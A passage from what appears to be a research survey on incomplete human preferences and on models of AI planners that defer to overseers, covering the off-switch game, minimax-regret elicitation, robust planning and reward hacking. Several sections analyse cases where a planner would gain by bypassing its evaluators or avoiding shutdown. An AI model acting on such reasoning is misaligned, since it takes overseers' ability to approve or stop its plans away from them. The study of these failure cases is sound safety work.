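| Cohen, Jaffray and Said | "I do not know" | the experimenter chose | about 10% |
| Gerasimou | 50 choices fit a model with gaps | 30p for waiting, where allowed | 22% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | waiting at least once | 50p or £1 | about 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | "don't know" at least once | algorithm learned less | 39% |
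| Cettolin and Riedl | repeated use of a random device | a random choice | about 50% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | randomising over a range of sums | a random choice | 50–75% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | "unsure" about some sums | none | 87% |

Much of the variation comes from the experiments' designs. People who lean slightly towards one headset may choose it to save £1, but will readily say they are unsure if saying so is free. The results also depend on the questions asked. Cubitt and colleagues compared a fixed gamble with a sure sum that rose in small steps, so every subject faced the sums that were hardest to compare with the gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti spread their gambles more widely and included some easy comparisons. A measure that counts anyone who shows a sign of a gap in their preferences even once will also rise with the number of questions.

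There is therefore no single figure for how many people have incomplete preferences. The evidence is stronger that a substantial minority will decline to rank some options even when they have a reason to rank them, and that forcing these people to choose makes their choices less consistent.

The experiments agree less about the source of the gaps. Cettolin and Riedl found many gaps when the odds were unknown and almost none when subjects compared a known gamble with a sure payment. Nielsen and Rigotti found almost as many gaps with known odds as with unknown ones. Wording may explain part of this difference. Cettolin and Riedl labelled the random device "I am indifferent", and people unsure how much risk to take might not think that described them. But the same label did not deter subjects when the odds were unknown. Until someone tests both methods on the same subjects, it would be unwise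 to assume that the gaps come mainly from taste or mainly from belief.

### Consistent answers about unfamiliar things

The subjects in these experiments chose among small sums of money, headsets and gift cards. They had spent money all their lives, and each option had only a few features. If some people cannot rank even these, inability to rank whole societies is probably more common, though none of the experiments tested this. Unfamiliar options create another problem, because people may give definite and consistent answers even if they had no ranking before the questions began.

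The best-known evidence comes from "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They showed business students several products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

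The same researchers then used an experience with no market price, listening to an unpleasant noise through headphones. After hearing a sample, some subjects were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All of them then stated how much they would need to be paid to listen for different lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Someone who saw only these later answers would find a sensible relation between duration and price, but could not tell that the opening question had influenced how high the prices were.

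In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that the first question they asked people could affect whether they saw an experience as good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. The first group then tended to offer money and the second to ask for it, and both named larger sums for longer readings.

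Replications suggest that these effects are real but often smaller than the first experiments indicated. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A later meta-analysis, *Anchoring in Economics* by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021), found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. The absence of an effect on gambles fits the idea that arbitrary numbers have less influence where people already know what they want. The weak result for the noise is harder to explain this way, because few people have a settled price for hearing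 a noise.

Researchers who put a monetary value on environmental damage face a problem more like the planner's. They ask people how much they would pay to prevent an oil spill or protect a wetland, which few respondents have ever had to consider. In 1993, an expert panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government that such surveys should let people decline to answer. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998), Richard Carson and colleagues tested this advice by repeating a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill with an added option not to vote. Counting people who chose this option as voting against the proposed programme gave about the same split of votes and estimated willingness to pay as the original survey.

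This suggests that most people who would rather not vote will reject a programme if they have to decide, as Bewley's inertia predicts, though some may simply dislike the cost and be reluctant to say so. Either way, the original survey counted them as opponents. A planner that offered only "yes" and "no" would make the same mistake. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) criticises methods for training AI systems that also make this mistake by treating every forced choice as a firm judgement.

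Burone and Decancq (2026) show in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that a person's incomplete preferences determine only a range for their measured well-being. To turn these ranges into a complete ranking of who is worst off, an analyst must add a value judgement.

### Two sets of answers from one evaluator

The anchoring experiments imply that a planner could obtain a complete and orderly ranking from an evaluator who began without one. Suppose the planner first asks whether one point of self-direction is worth 1.5 points of freedom from suffering, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on self-direction. If the evaluator accepts that rate as a starting point and answers every later question to match, B scores 7.6, A 6 and C 5.2. If the planner instead starts with a rate of two-thirds of a point, the weight is 0.4, and C scores 7.8,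 A 6 and B 5.4.

Both sets of answers are transitive, satisfy independence and stay within the range the evaluators had agreed on, so a consistency check would not reveal that the opening question had decided between B and C. More practice might not help either. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that subjects who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information about the headsets. These subjects may have been discovering what they wanted, or they may have settled on a rule and kept to it.

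The planner can test for this by randomizing the opening question across evaluators, or across sessions with the same evaluator. If the estimated weight stays near 0.6 whatever the opening question, that is good evidence that the evaluators already had a ranking. If the estimate shifts between 0.4 and 0.6 with the opening question, the evaluators had not settled the weight within that range, and the planner should keep the whole range instead of averaging the answers. The planner should also tell evaluators that the opening number is random, because those who take it for expert advice may change their answers for a good reason.

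## Models and simulations of machines that defer to people

When evaluators give hesitant or shifting answers, a planner can leave the decision to them. Researchers have formally modeled when a machine designed to serve a person's preferences would defer in this way. In most of these models, the machine has reason to defer if it is unsure what the person prefers and the person can tell good plans from bad ones. An evaluator who has no ranking of a plan against the status quo doesn't meet the second condition, so the usual argument for deferring doesn't apply.

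### The off-switch game

Most later work builds on a model from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, which it does not know exactly. Let U be the plan's value to the human, where switching off is worth 0, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan of value U. Waiting then beats the better of the other two options by

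E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the plan exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the machine in the running example proposes world B and believes that the evaluators have a hidden weight, equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Compared with S, B is worth −0.7 or 3.7, which averages 1.5. If the machine waits, the evaluators block B in the first case and allow it in the second, for an average of 1.85, which is 0.35 more than if it acts immediately.

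People also make mistakes. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the gain from waiting is

v·E[π′(U)] − |m|·Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and a correction is any decision that overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the machine is unsure and the human's approval follows the plan's value, but not when the machine is confident and the human often errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

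Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible. In the same paper's simulations, machines with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and they lost more value when they had more plans to choose from.

Later papers found other exceptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the machine may know things the human does not, and it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. A planner that has studied world B in far more detail than its evaluators also knows things they do not. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn the person's actual preferences. If the person's preferences have a gap, there may be no preference to learn. The standard models leave this case out. *Corrigible Assistance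 in One Round* (2026), for example, still assumes that the human knows the objective and the machine does not.

### One utility function and a fallible person

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the game so that the machine learns from data. They extended the model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The person first sends the machine a list of comparisons between options. The machine estimates the person's utility function u from the list and looks for a plan x that improves on the status quo o. It then has three possible payoffs:

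- if it acts, u(x)
- if it does nothing, u(o)
- if it defers, u(x) when the person approves the plan and u(o) when they do not.

The person judges each option with a normally distributed random error, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and picks the one that seems better. They approve the plan with probability Φ((u(x) − u(o)) / (√2·σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As σ approaches zero, the person's choices approach those of a rational person. This model of error is more realistic than the one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where an irrational human minimises their own utility.

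The results depend on whether the person makes errors and whether the machine is uncertain. The table shows the machine's expected payoff from proposing B in each case.

| Machine's belief about w | Act | Do nothing | Defer, no errors | Defer, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.28 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.85 | 6.73 |

A machine that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by deferring to someone who never errs, and loses by deferring to someone who does, because it regards every disagreement as a mistake. An uncertain machine always does at least as well by deferring to a person who never errs as by acting on its own. If the person can err, whether the machine does better by deferring depends on how large the errors are. If σ were 3 instead of 1, deferring would be worth only 6.34, and the machine would act on its own.

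Benavoli and colleagues checked these results in 1,000 simulated runs. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and estimated the function from those comparisons in four ways. The first method kept only the most probable function, as an ordinary neural network would. The Laplace approximation and expectation propagation also estimated the uncertainty, using normal distributions. The fourth method used sampling and did not assume a normal distribution. The machine with the single estimate never deferred. The other three made decisions similar to one another's, and the sampling method came closest to the optimal decisions.

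The theorem already implies the first result. The similarity of the other three is more informative, because it suggests that an estimate of uncertainty that takes little compute is much better than none. But every simulated person had a single utility function, so these runs do not test what happens when a person's preferences are incomplete.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person with two utility functions, if forced to choose between options they cannot rank, looks to the machine like a fallible person with one. They suppose that the person combines the functions u₁ and u₂ using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. The weight has an average of t and follows a beta distribution, whose strength parameter s is larger when the weight varies less. Let d₁ be the first option's advantage over the second under u₁,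 and d₂ its advantage under u₂. The probability of choosing the first option is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

The numerator is the first option's advantage under the single function t·u₁ + (1 − t)·u₂. The denominator plays the same role as the error term √2·σ in the earlier formula, but it varies between pairs of options and is largest when the two functions disagree strongly.

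In the running example, u₁ can be the score for self-direction and u₂ the score for freedom from suffering. If t = 0.5 and s = 25, then τ = 0.1, so the weight nearly always falls between 0.3 and 0.7, the range the evaluators accept.

| Forced choice | d₁ | d₂ | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or S | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B or S | 7 | −4 | 91% |
| C or S | −5 | 8 | 88% |
| B or A | 6 | −5 | 68% |
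| B or C | 12 | −12 | 50% |

A machine that fits a single function to these choices, and is certain of it, will value B at 6.5 and S at 5. It will treat the 9% of refusals as errors and carry out B without asking. But the evaluators refuse B when their weight falls below 4/11, where B is worse than S, and they have never ruled out such weights.

A designer could infer from the pattern of choices that the evaluators' weight was varying. Someone with one utility function and equally large errors in every comparison, who chose B over S 91% of the time, would choose S over A about 18% of the time, because A's lead over S is smaller than B's. The evaluators never choose S over A. But the designer could not infer that the evaluators had a gap, because a person with a definite weight that changed with their mood would make the same choices.

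### Allowing the answer "incomparable"

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, so that the machine can learn several utility functions instead of one. Each payoff is then a list of values, one for each function. The person approves a plan only if it is better under every function and otherwise keeps the status quo, as Bewley's inertia requires. They conclude that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better under every function.

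Being undominated is weaker than being best. Suppose the machine knows the evaluators' range of weights and considers B. If it defers, they keep S, which is undominated because it beats B at w = 0.3. Acting on B is also undominated, because B beats S at w = 0.7. So the theorem does not imply that the machine should ask first. Benavoli and colleagues say that a machine facing incomparable actions remains undecided and takes no action, but that rule does not follow from the theorem.

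Even the weaker guarantee can fail when the machine is uncertain. Suppose the planner has a new plan and thinks the evaluators are equally likely to give it B's scores or C's. They would refuse it either way, so deferring yields S, which is worth 5 at every weight. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6.7 at w = 0.3 and 6.3 at w = 0.7, the same as the coin toss M. Acting is better under every function, so it dominates deferring.

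The published proof does not account for this because it applies the single-utility argument to each function separately. That would be valid if the person's decision always produced the higher value under every function, but no decision can do that when the functions disagree. The problem also arises in less contrived cases. Suppose the planner's beliefs about a plan's advantage under two functions are independent normal distributions, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting is worth 1 on average under each function, but deferring is worth only about 0.91, because the evaluators block every plan on which the functions disagree.

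A planner that relied on expected value could therefore have a reason to bypass its evaluators because it expected them to find the plan hard to rank. Someone who accepts negative dominance would deny that acting is better in the first case, since the evaluators prefer neither possible result to S. It is safer if deference doesn't depend on the calculation at all. Benavoli and colleagues do this for shutdown commands by giving them absolute priority over the machine's task, so no gain in the task can justify disobedience. Designers could give the same priority to a rule against carrying out unapproved plans.

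### Deferring to someone who has no ranking

In the original off-switch game, a machine can infer from a rational person's refusal that its plan would have made things worse, so it loses nothing by being switched off. When the evaluators' preferences don't rank the plan (B) against the outcome of a refusal (S), the machine can infer only that they do not definitely prefer B. If it keeps proposing B, it will keep getting S and learn nothing more about which is better.

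The evaluators might instead pick haphazardly, as people sometimes do when they feel they must answer. Their approval would then be unrelated to the plan's value, so π′(U) in the formula for a fallible human would be zero and the gain from deferring could not be positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a human who decides purely at random, because a random mixture of acting and stopping is never worth more than the better of the two.

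The planner still has a reason to defer, because deferring protects the evaluators from being moved into a world they have not chosen. But it does not help them find a better one, and the result depends heavily on which plans the planner proposes. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways of selecting a plan. One looks for the largest expected improvement. Another, which they call "corporate", looks for the plan the person is most likely to approve. They suggest it would suit companies that earn more when people use their systems often. With a rational person whose utility the machine knows, the corporate strategy is inferior because it accepts any improvement, however small. It may work better for evaluators with gaps. A planner looking for the largest improvement at an average weight of 0.5 would propose B or C and end up with S, while one looking for approval would propose A and get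 it.

### Questions that narrow the range

The planner can also ask the evaluators the question again in a form that is easier to answer. This can fill gaps that exist only because the analyst lacks information, but not those that *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) calls intrinsic to the preferences.

Computer scientists have developed efficient methods, based on minimax regret, for handling gaps in the analyst's information. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study problems in which a machine makes a series of decisions without knowing exactly how much a person values each result. The machine keeps every set of values that fits the answers so far and finds the minimax regret policy. It then asks about an uncertain value that has a large effect on that policy or its strongest alternative. A typical question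 is whether a result is worth at least b, the midpoint of the remaining range, so either answer halves the range. *RIGA* (2023) gives the usual stopping rule, which is to keep asking until the smallest achievable maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance.

The method can find a good policy while leaving most of the person's values unknown. Regan and Boutilier tested it on 20 random problems with 50 unknown values each. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the ranges of possible values still had 68% of their original total length. A simpler method that always asked about the widest range reduced the total length to 16% but lowered regret more slowly. The regret method needed to ask about only 12% of the 900 unknown values in a problem about allocating computing resources. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports that a related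 method, which selects all its questions in advance, halved worst-case regret on average in tests on random data.

If the evaluators in the running example have a hidden weight, one or two questions will identify the best option. Before any questions, A has the smallest maximum regret, 3.1. The question "A or B?" divides the range of weights at 5/11. If the evaluators choose B, the weight lies between 5/11 and 0.7, and B now has the smallest maximum regret, about 1.1. If they choose A, the weight lies between 0.3 and 5/11, where C is always best, so the planner can choose C with no regret. The question "B or C?" is more efficient, since either answer identifies the best option.

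These inferences are dangerous if there is no hidden weight. If evaluators choose A over B because they prefer a familiar reform to a radical change, the method would count their choice as a vote for C, a world in which they have no say over their lives. If they answer "I cannot say", they rule out no weights, so the maximum regret remains 3.1, and a planner that keeps asking until regret is small will never stop. The most informative question for the method, "B or C?", is also likely to be among the hardest for them to answer.

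Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the options being compared are nearly equal. Benavoli and colleagues also model people who cannot detect small differences, but they distinguish this from real incomparability. The distinction has large effects in the running example, such as when the planner takes "I cannot say" to mean that two options differ by at most half a point.

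| Question | Weights left after "I cannot say" | Best option throughout that range |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.41 to 0.50 | C |
| A or C? | 0.50 to 0.58 | B |

The evaluators give the same answer to both questions, meaning only that they have no ranking. Yet the planner would send them to C after the first question and to B after the second. A planner that treats a missing ranking as a near-tie can therefore choose between two radically different worlds by choosing which question to ask.

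### The costs of asking

Questions take time and effort. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending a message carries any penalty, a machine with no uncertainty will never defer, even to someone who makes no errors. An uncertain machine will defer only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. For B, the gain was 0.35 with a faultless person and 0.23 with a fallible one. A planner that subtracted half a point for asking would therefore do B without checking first in both cases. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise the machine for asking.

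*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) values a question by how much its answer improves the result, and notes that some questions are valuable mainly because they make later ones useful. The calculation should also include the chance that the evaluators have no answer. If they have a hidden weight, equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, asking "B or C?" leads to an option worth 8.9 on average, which is 2.9 more than A. If the planner thinks there is only a 10% chance that such a weight exists, and would choose A otherwise, the expected gain from asking is 0.29.

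Delay also has a drawback, because while the planner keeps S and waits for answers, the evaluators go without the extra point that A would give them at every weight. The planner could reduce this loss by proposing A as a temporary measure, if A is reversible and does not rule out B or C later.

The most serious drawback is that a question may create the preference it is supposed to discover, as anchored answers show. Careful wording does not remove this risk. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers prepared 18 questions about preferences that their scenarios had left open. Each offered two options and described a benefit and a downside of each. Even a question this balanced makes someone with no view pick a side. The study also left one of the three decisions in each scenario unasked, so that the researchers could compare it with the others. Besides randomising its opening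 question, a planner could use a similar design, asking some evaluators about B and C early and others only at the end.

### Assistants that ask or abstain

Recent benchmarks test whether language models ask questions when they should. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. Some problems hid one comparison from a ranking, which left two possible complete rankings. The model should take an action that is acceptable under both rankings if there is one, and otherwise ask about the missing comparison. Other problems left the group's objective open. Others set constraints that nobody could meet, and the model had to propose the least disruptive permitted change.

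OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 problems. Of its 321 failures, 303 came in problems where it should simply have acted. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in such problems. Both models were therefore much better at recognising when they needed to intervene than when they did not. The instructions explain part of this difference. When Li and colleagues spelled out the required form of the answer in a separate set of paired problems, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 98% of pairs, up from 77%.

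By this standard, an assistant that had to pick the best of the four options in the running example should ask whether the weight is above or below 0.5, because no option is best across the whole range. In the benchmark's follow-up experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information whenever a model asked properly, and GPT-6-Astra then completed 99% of the tasks. The benchmark does not test what happens if the evaluators cannot answer.

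*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) includes simulated users who sometimes have no answer. If the assistant asks about something that a user's list of preferences does not cover, the user replies that they have no preferences and tells it to use its best judgement. That reply is reasonable when the question concerns the format of a database query. If evaluators who could not rank B and C gave the same reply, they would be letting the planner choose their society.

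The scoring rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026) are more cautious. An agent fails if it picks among ambiguous options without asking the user, and passes if it presents the candidates and lets the user choose. But this too assumes that the user can choose. Evaluators need to be able to answer either "I don't mind", which permits the planner to pick either option, or "I cannot rank these", which does not.

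## Models of machines that keep to plans every admissible ranking accepts

Evaluators who answer "I cannot rank these" about B and C still prefer A to S, and a planner can act on that preference. Research on incomplete preferences, on which Li and colleagues build their benchmark, distinguishes necessary outcomes from possible ones. A is a necessary improvement on S because it is better under every admissible ranking, while B and C are only possible improvements. Necessary improvements are easy to find among four options, but real plans have many steps with uncertain results, and there are too many to compare one by one, so researchers have looked for ways to compute a cautious plan directly.

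### Planning with a set of reward functions

The usual model of planning over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (ways the world can be), actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r gives each action in each state a value r(s, a). A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

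For evaluators with gaps, a set R of reward functions replaces the single one. A maximin planner looks for the policy whose lowest return across R is highest. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find it with linear programming. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way as the rewards. The return is then the sum of μ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in μ. A list of non-negative numbers μ describes some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

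Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ·Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)·P(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. If R contains the functions r₁ to r_K, the planner maximises a number t subject to these conditions and

t ≤ Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) for every i from 1 to K.

The same approach works when R is a polytope, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A linear quantity is always lowest at one of a polytope's corners, so the planner can use the corners as its list of functions. When there are too many corners to list, linear programming duality turns the search for the worst reward function into a maximisation, which the planner can combine with its own maximisation. The range of weights in the running example has only two corners, 0.3 and 0.7.

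Uncertainty about rewards is easier to handle than uncertainty about the outcomes of actions, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. When both are uncertain, even deciding whether the worst-case return of a single fixed policy falls below a given level can be NP-hard.

### A cautious programme that gambles

In the running example, the linear programme would choose the nearly even lottery between B and C, which is worth 6.5 at every weight, half a point more than A. Grand-Clément gives a simple case that shows why, with one state and two actions, where each action yields a reward of 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Neither action alone guarantees more than 0, but taking each half the time guarantees an average of a half. Since B and C are both radical worlds, the lottery would be certain to put the planner in one, which the method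 is intended to prevent.

Designers could forbid the planner to randomise, and it would then choose A. But this would not cover actions whose results are uncertain anyway, such as a social experiment that might end in either B or C. A stricter rule takes the lowest value of each possible outcome first and averages afterwards. B's lowest value is 4.3 and C's is 3.9, so the lottery is worth about 4.1, which is less than S. The stricter value is never higher than the ordinary guarantee, so any plan that scores above 5 under this rule still beats S at every weight. The rule also permits small risks, since a plan with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of B is worth 5.98.

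If the evaluators, asked directly, do prefer the coin toss between B and C to A, the planner could make an exception for it.

### Computing the smallest regret

Regan and Boutilier minimise the largest regret instead. If f and g are the visit frequencies of two policies (the numbers μ above), their planner solves

min over f of max over r in R and g of (r·g − r·f).

The rival policy g can be different for each reward function, so f always competes with the best policy under the same function.

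This is not a linear programme, because r and g both vary and are multiplied together. Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between two smaller problems. It first finds the best policy against a short list of pairs, each a reward function and a rival policy. It then searches all possible pairs for the one that gives this policy the largest regret, adds that pair to the list, and repeats both steps. When no pair gives the policy more regret than those already listed, the policy is optimal.

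Suppose the planner may not randomise, and the list for the running example starts with the pair w = 0.3 and C. The best reply is C, which has no regret against that pair. The search then finds that C falls 4.8 short of B at w = 0.7. With both pairs on the list, the best reply is A, whose regrets are 3.1 and 2.7, and the search finds no larger regret for A. If the planner may randomise, it ends with an even coin toss between B and C, whose largest regret is 2.4. Minimising regret therefore requires the same safeguard against gambling as maximin.

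The search step needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier found that a linear approximation of this step kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, as *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes, so a fast exact method for all cases is unlikely.

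Maximin takes less computing, but in Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems with ten states and five actions, the regret policies came much closer to the true optimum. Maximin focuses on the reward function under which everything goes badly, even if no policy could do better there. Regret counts a bad result against a policy only if another policy would have avoided it.

### Building the set from comparisons

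Someone has to supply the set R before a machine can use it. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) build a set of all the utility functions that agree with a person's stated preferences between lotteries and have certain general properties, such as risk aversion. According to *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020), this approach grew into a field called preference robust optimisation.

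Armbruster and Delage show how to solve three versions of the problem. One maximises the lowest expected utility across the set. Another requires the chosen lottery to dominate a benchmark, meaning that its expected utility is at least as high as the benchmark's under every function in the set. With S as the benchmark, this is nearly the rule of making only necessary improvements, and the planner needs another objective to choose among the plans that meet the requirement.

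The third version maximises the lowest certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount exactly as good as the lottery. Rescaling one utility function can change what maximin recommends, and this version helps with that problem. In the running example, balanced worlds with equal scores can serve as sure amounts. At w = 0.3, B is exactly as good as a world with scores of 4.3 and 4.3. Doubling the function for that weight doubles the value of both worlds, so the equivalent stays at 4.3 and the planner still picks A. The evaluators would have to agree to use balanced worlds as the standard of comparison, but that is easier than agreeing on a weight.

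### A stated reward as evidence

Comparisons between familiar options give little information about unfamiliar ones. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) designed a robot to account for this. In their example, an engineer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has dirt paths and lawns in mind, so her reward function includes no penalty for lava. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

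Their robot treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the setting for which she wrote it. Let φ be the average features of the behaviour that her reward produces in training, such as time spent on grass, and let θ be a candidate for the true weights on those features. If θ were correct, the probability that she would state this reward is proportional to

exp(β·θ·φ),

where β is larger the better she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each θ. There is no lava in training, so changing the weight on lava changes nothing, and a large penalty for lava remains as likely as it was before she stated any reward.

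The robot samples several sets of weights and plans for the worst case among them. Maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because expected reward depends only on the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole route. A limited sample may contain no single set of weights that penalises every kind of dangerous ground.

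The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had an indicator for each type of terrain, and it did about as well with 50 raw measurements for each square and no indicator for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Alice's wishes were harder to infer in that case because the robot looks for a reward that is linear in the raw measurements, and the labels are not a linear function of them.

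In another test, two sensors agreed about all the terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it went to the square that both identified as the target. The evaluators may be in a similar position. If every reform they have judged so far raised or lowered both scores together, any weight would fit their past judgments. B and C are the first options for which the two scores diverge. A is better on both scores, so it corresponds to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

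### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods for learning rewards still choose one function that fits the data and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the option whose largest loss, over all the functions that fit, is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If loss is the shortfall from the best plan, the smallest worst-case loss for the four options is 3.1. No sure option meets a limit of 2, so evaluators who wanted that limit would have to provide more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

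Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ran maximin planners in simulations where following the stated reward is known to go wrong. They start with a reference policy and a proxy reward that has a correlation of ρ with the true reward in the situations the reference policy meets. Their set contains every reward function with that correlation. If the true reward is in the set, and the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy does not, its true improvement is at least

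ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − m²).

m is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's, and χ² measures how much the situations it meets differ from the reference policy's. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. With m = 1 and χ² = 2, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.46 if ρ is 0.9, but allows a loss of up to 0.37 if ρ is 0.5. A policy that enters wholly new situations has no guarantee, because the set includes functions under which those situations are arbitrarily bad.

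The simulations covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose, watering tomatoes and training a language model. The maximin policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimises the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. The true-reward result is more informative, since one would expect policies trained for the worst case to have better worst-case returns.

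Regret has been useful in a related problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training levels in which a proxy goal and the true goal usually call for the same behaviour. In one environment, the two goals called for different behaviour in only 1% of levels. Agents trained on random levels learned the proxy, while agents trained mainly on levels where they had high regret learned the true goal. But the experimenters could calculate regret because they knew the true goal, which evaluators without a ranking cannot supply.

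### Better than what?

A ranking accepts a plan only relative to some reference point, and the choice of reference point can matter more than the choice of rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that a worst-case planner is sensitive to which features count as zero. If the planner uses one of two actions as its reference point, it will take that action unless the other is better under every weight. The table shows the same effect in the running example. Each figure is an option's lowest gain, across the range of weights, over the reference world named at the top of the column.

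| Option | Measured from S | Measured from B | Measured from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| A | 1.0 | −2.7 | −3.1 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | −4.8 |
| C | −1.1 | −4.8 | 0 |

A planner that maximises the lowest gain picks A when it measures gains from S, B when it measures them from B, and C when it measures them from C. Whoever chooses the reference point can therefore make a very cautious planner choose either radical world.

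Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average features of the training behaviour. They suspected this was because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also considered using the robot's initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The initial state seems the better choice for evaluators facing unfamiliar worlds.

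If plans must "rank highly", we also need to define "highly". Suppose a plan must achieve a certain share of the best available value under every function. That share depends on where we set zero. A achieves at least 66% if we count from a score of zero, but only 24% if we count from S's score. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* avoids choosing a zero by limiting each policy's loss relative to the optimum under the same model. It then finds as many actions as possible that people can choose among freely without exceeding the limit. In the running example, a limit of 4.1 permits S and A, 3.1 permits only A, and 3 permits nothing.

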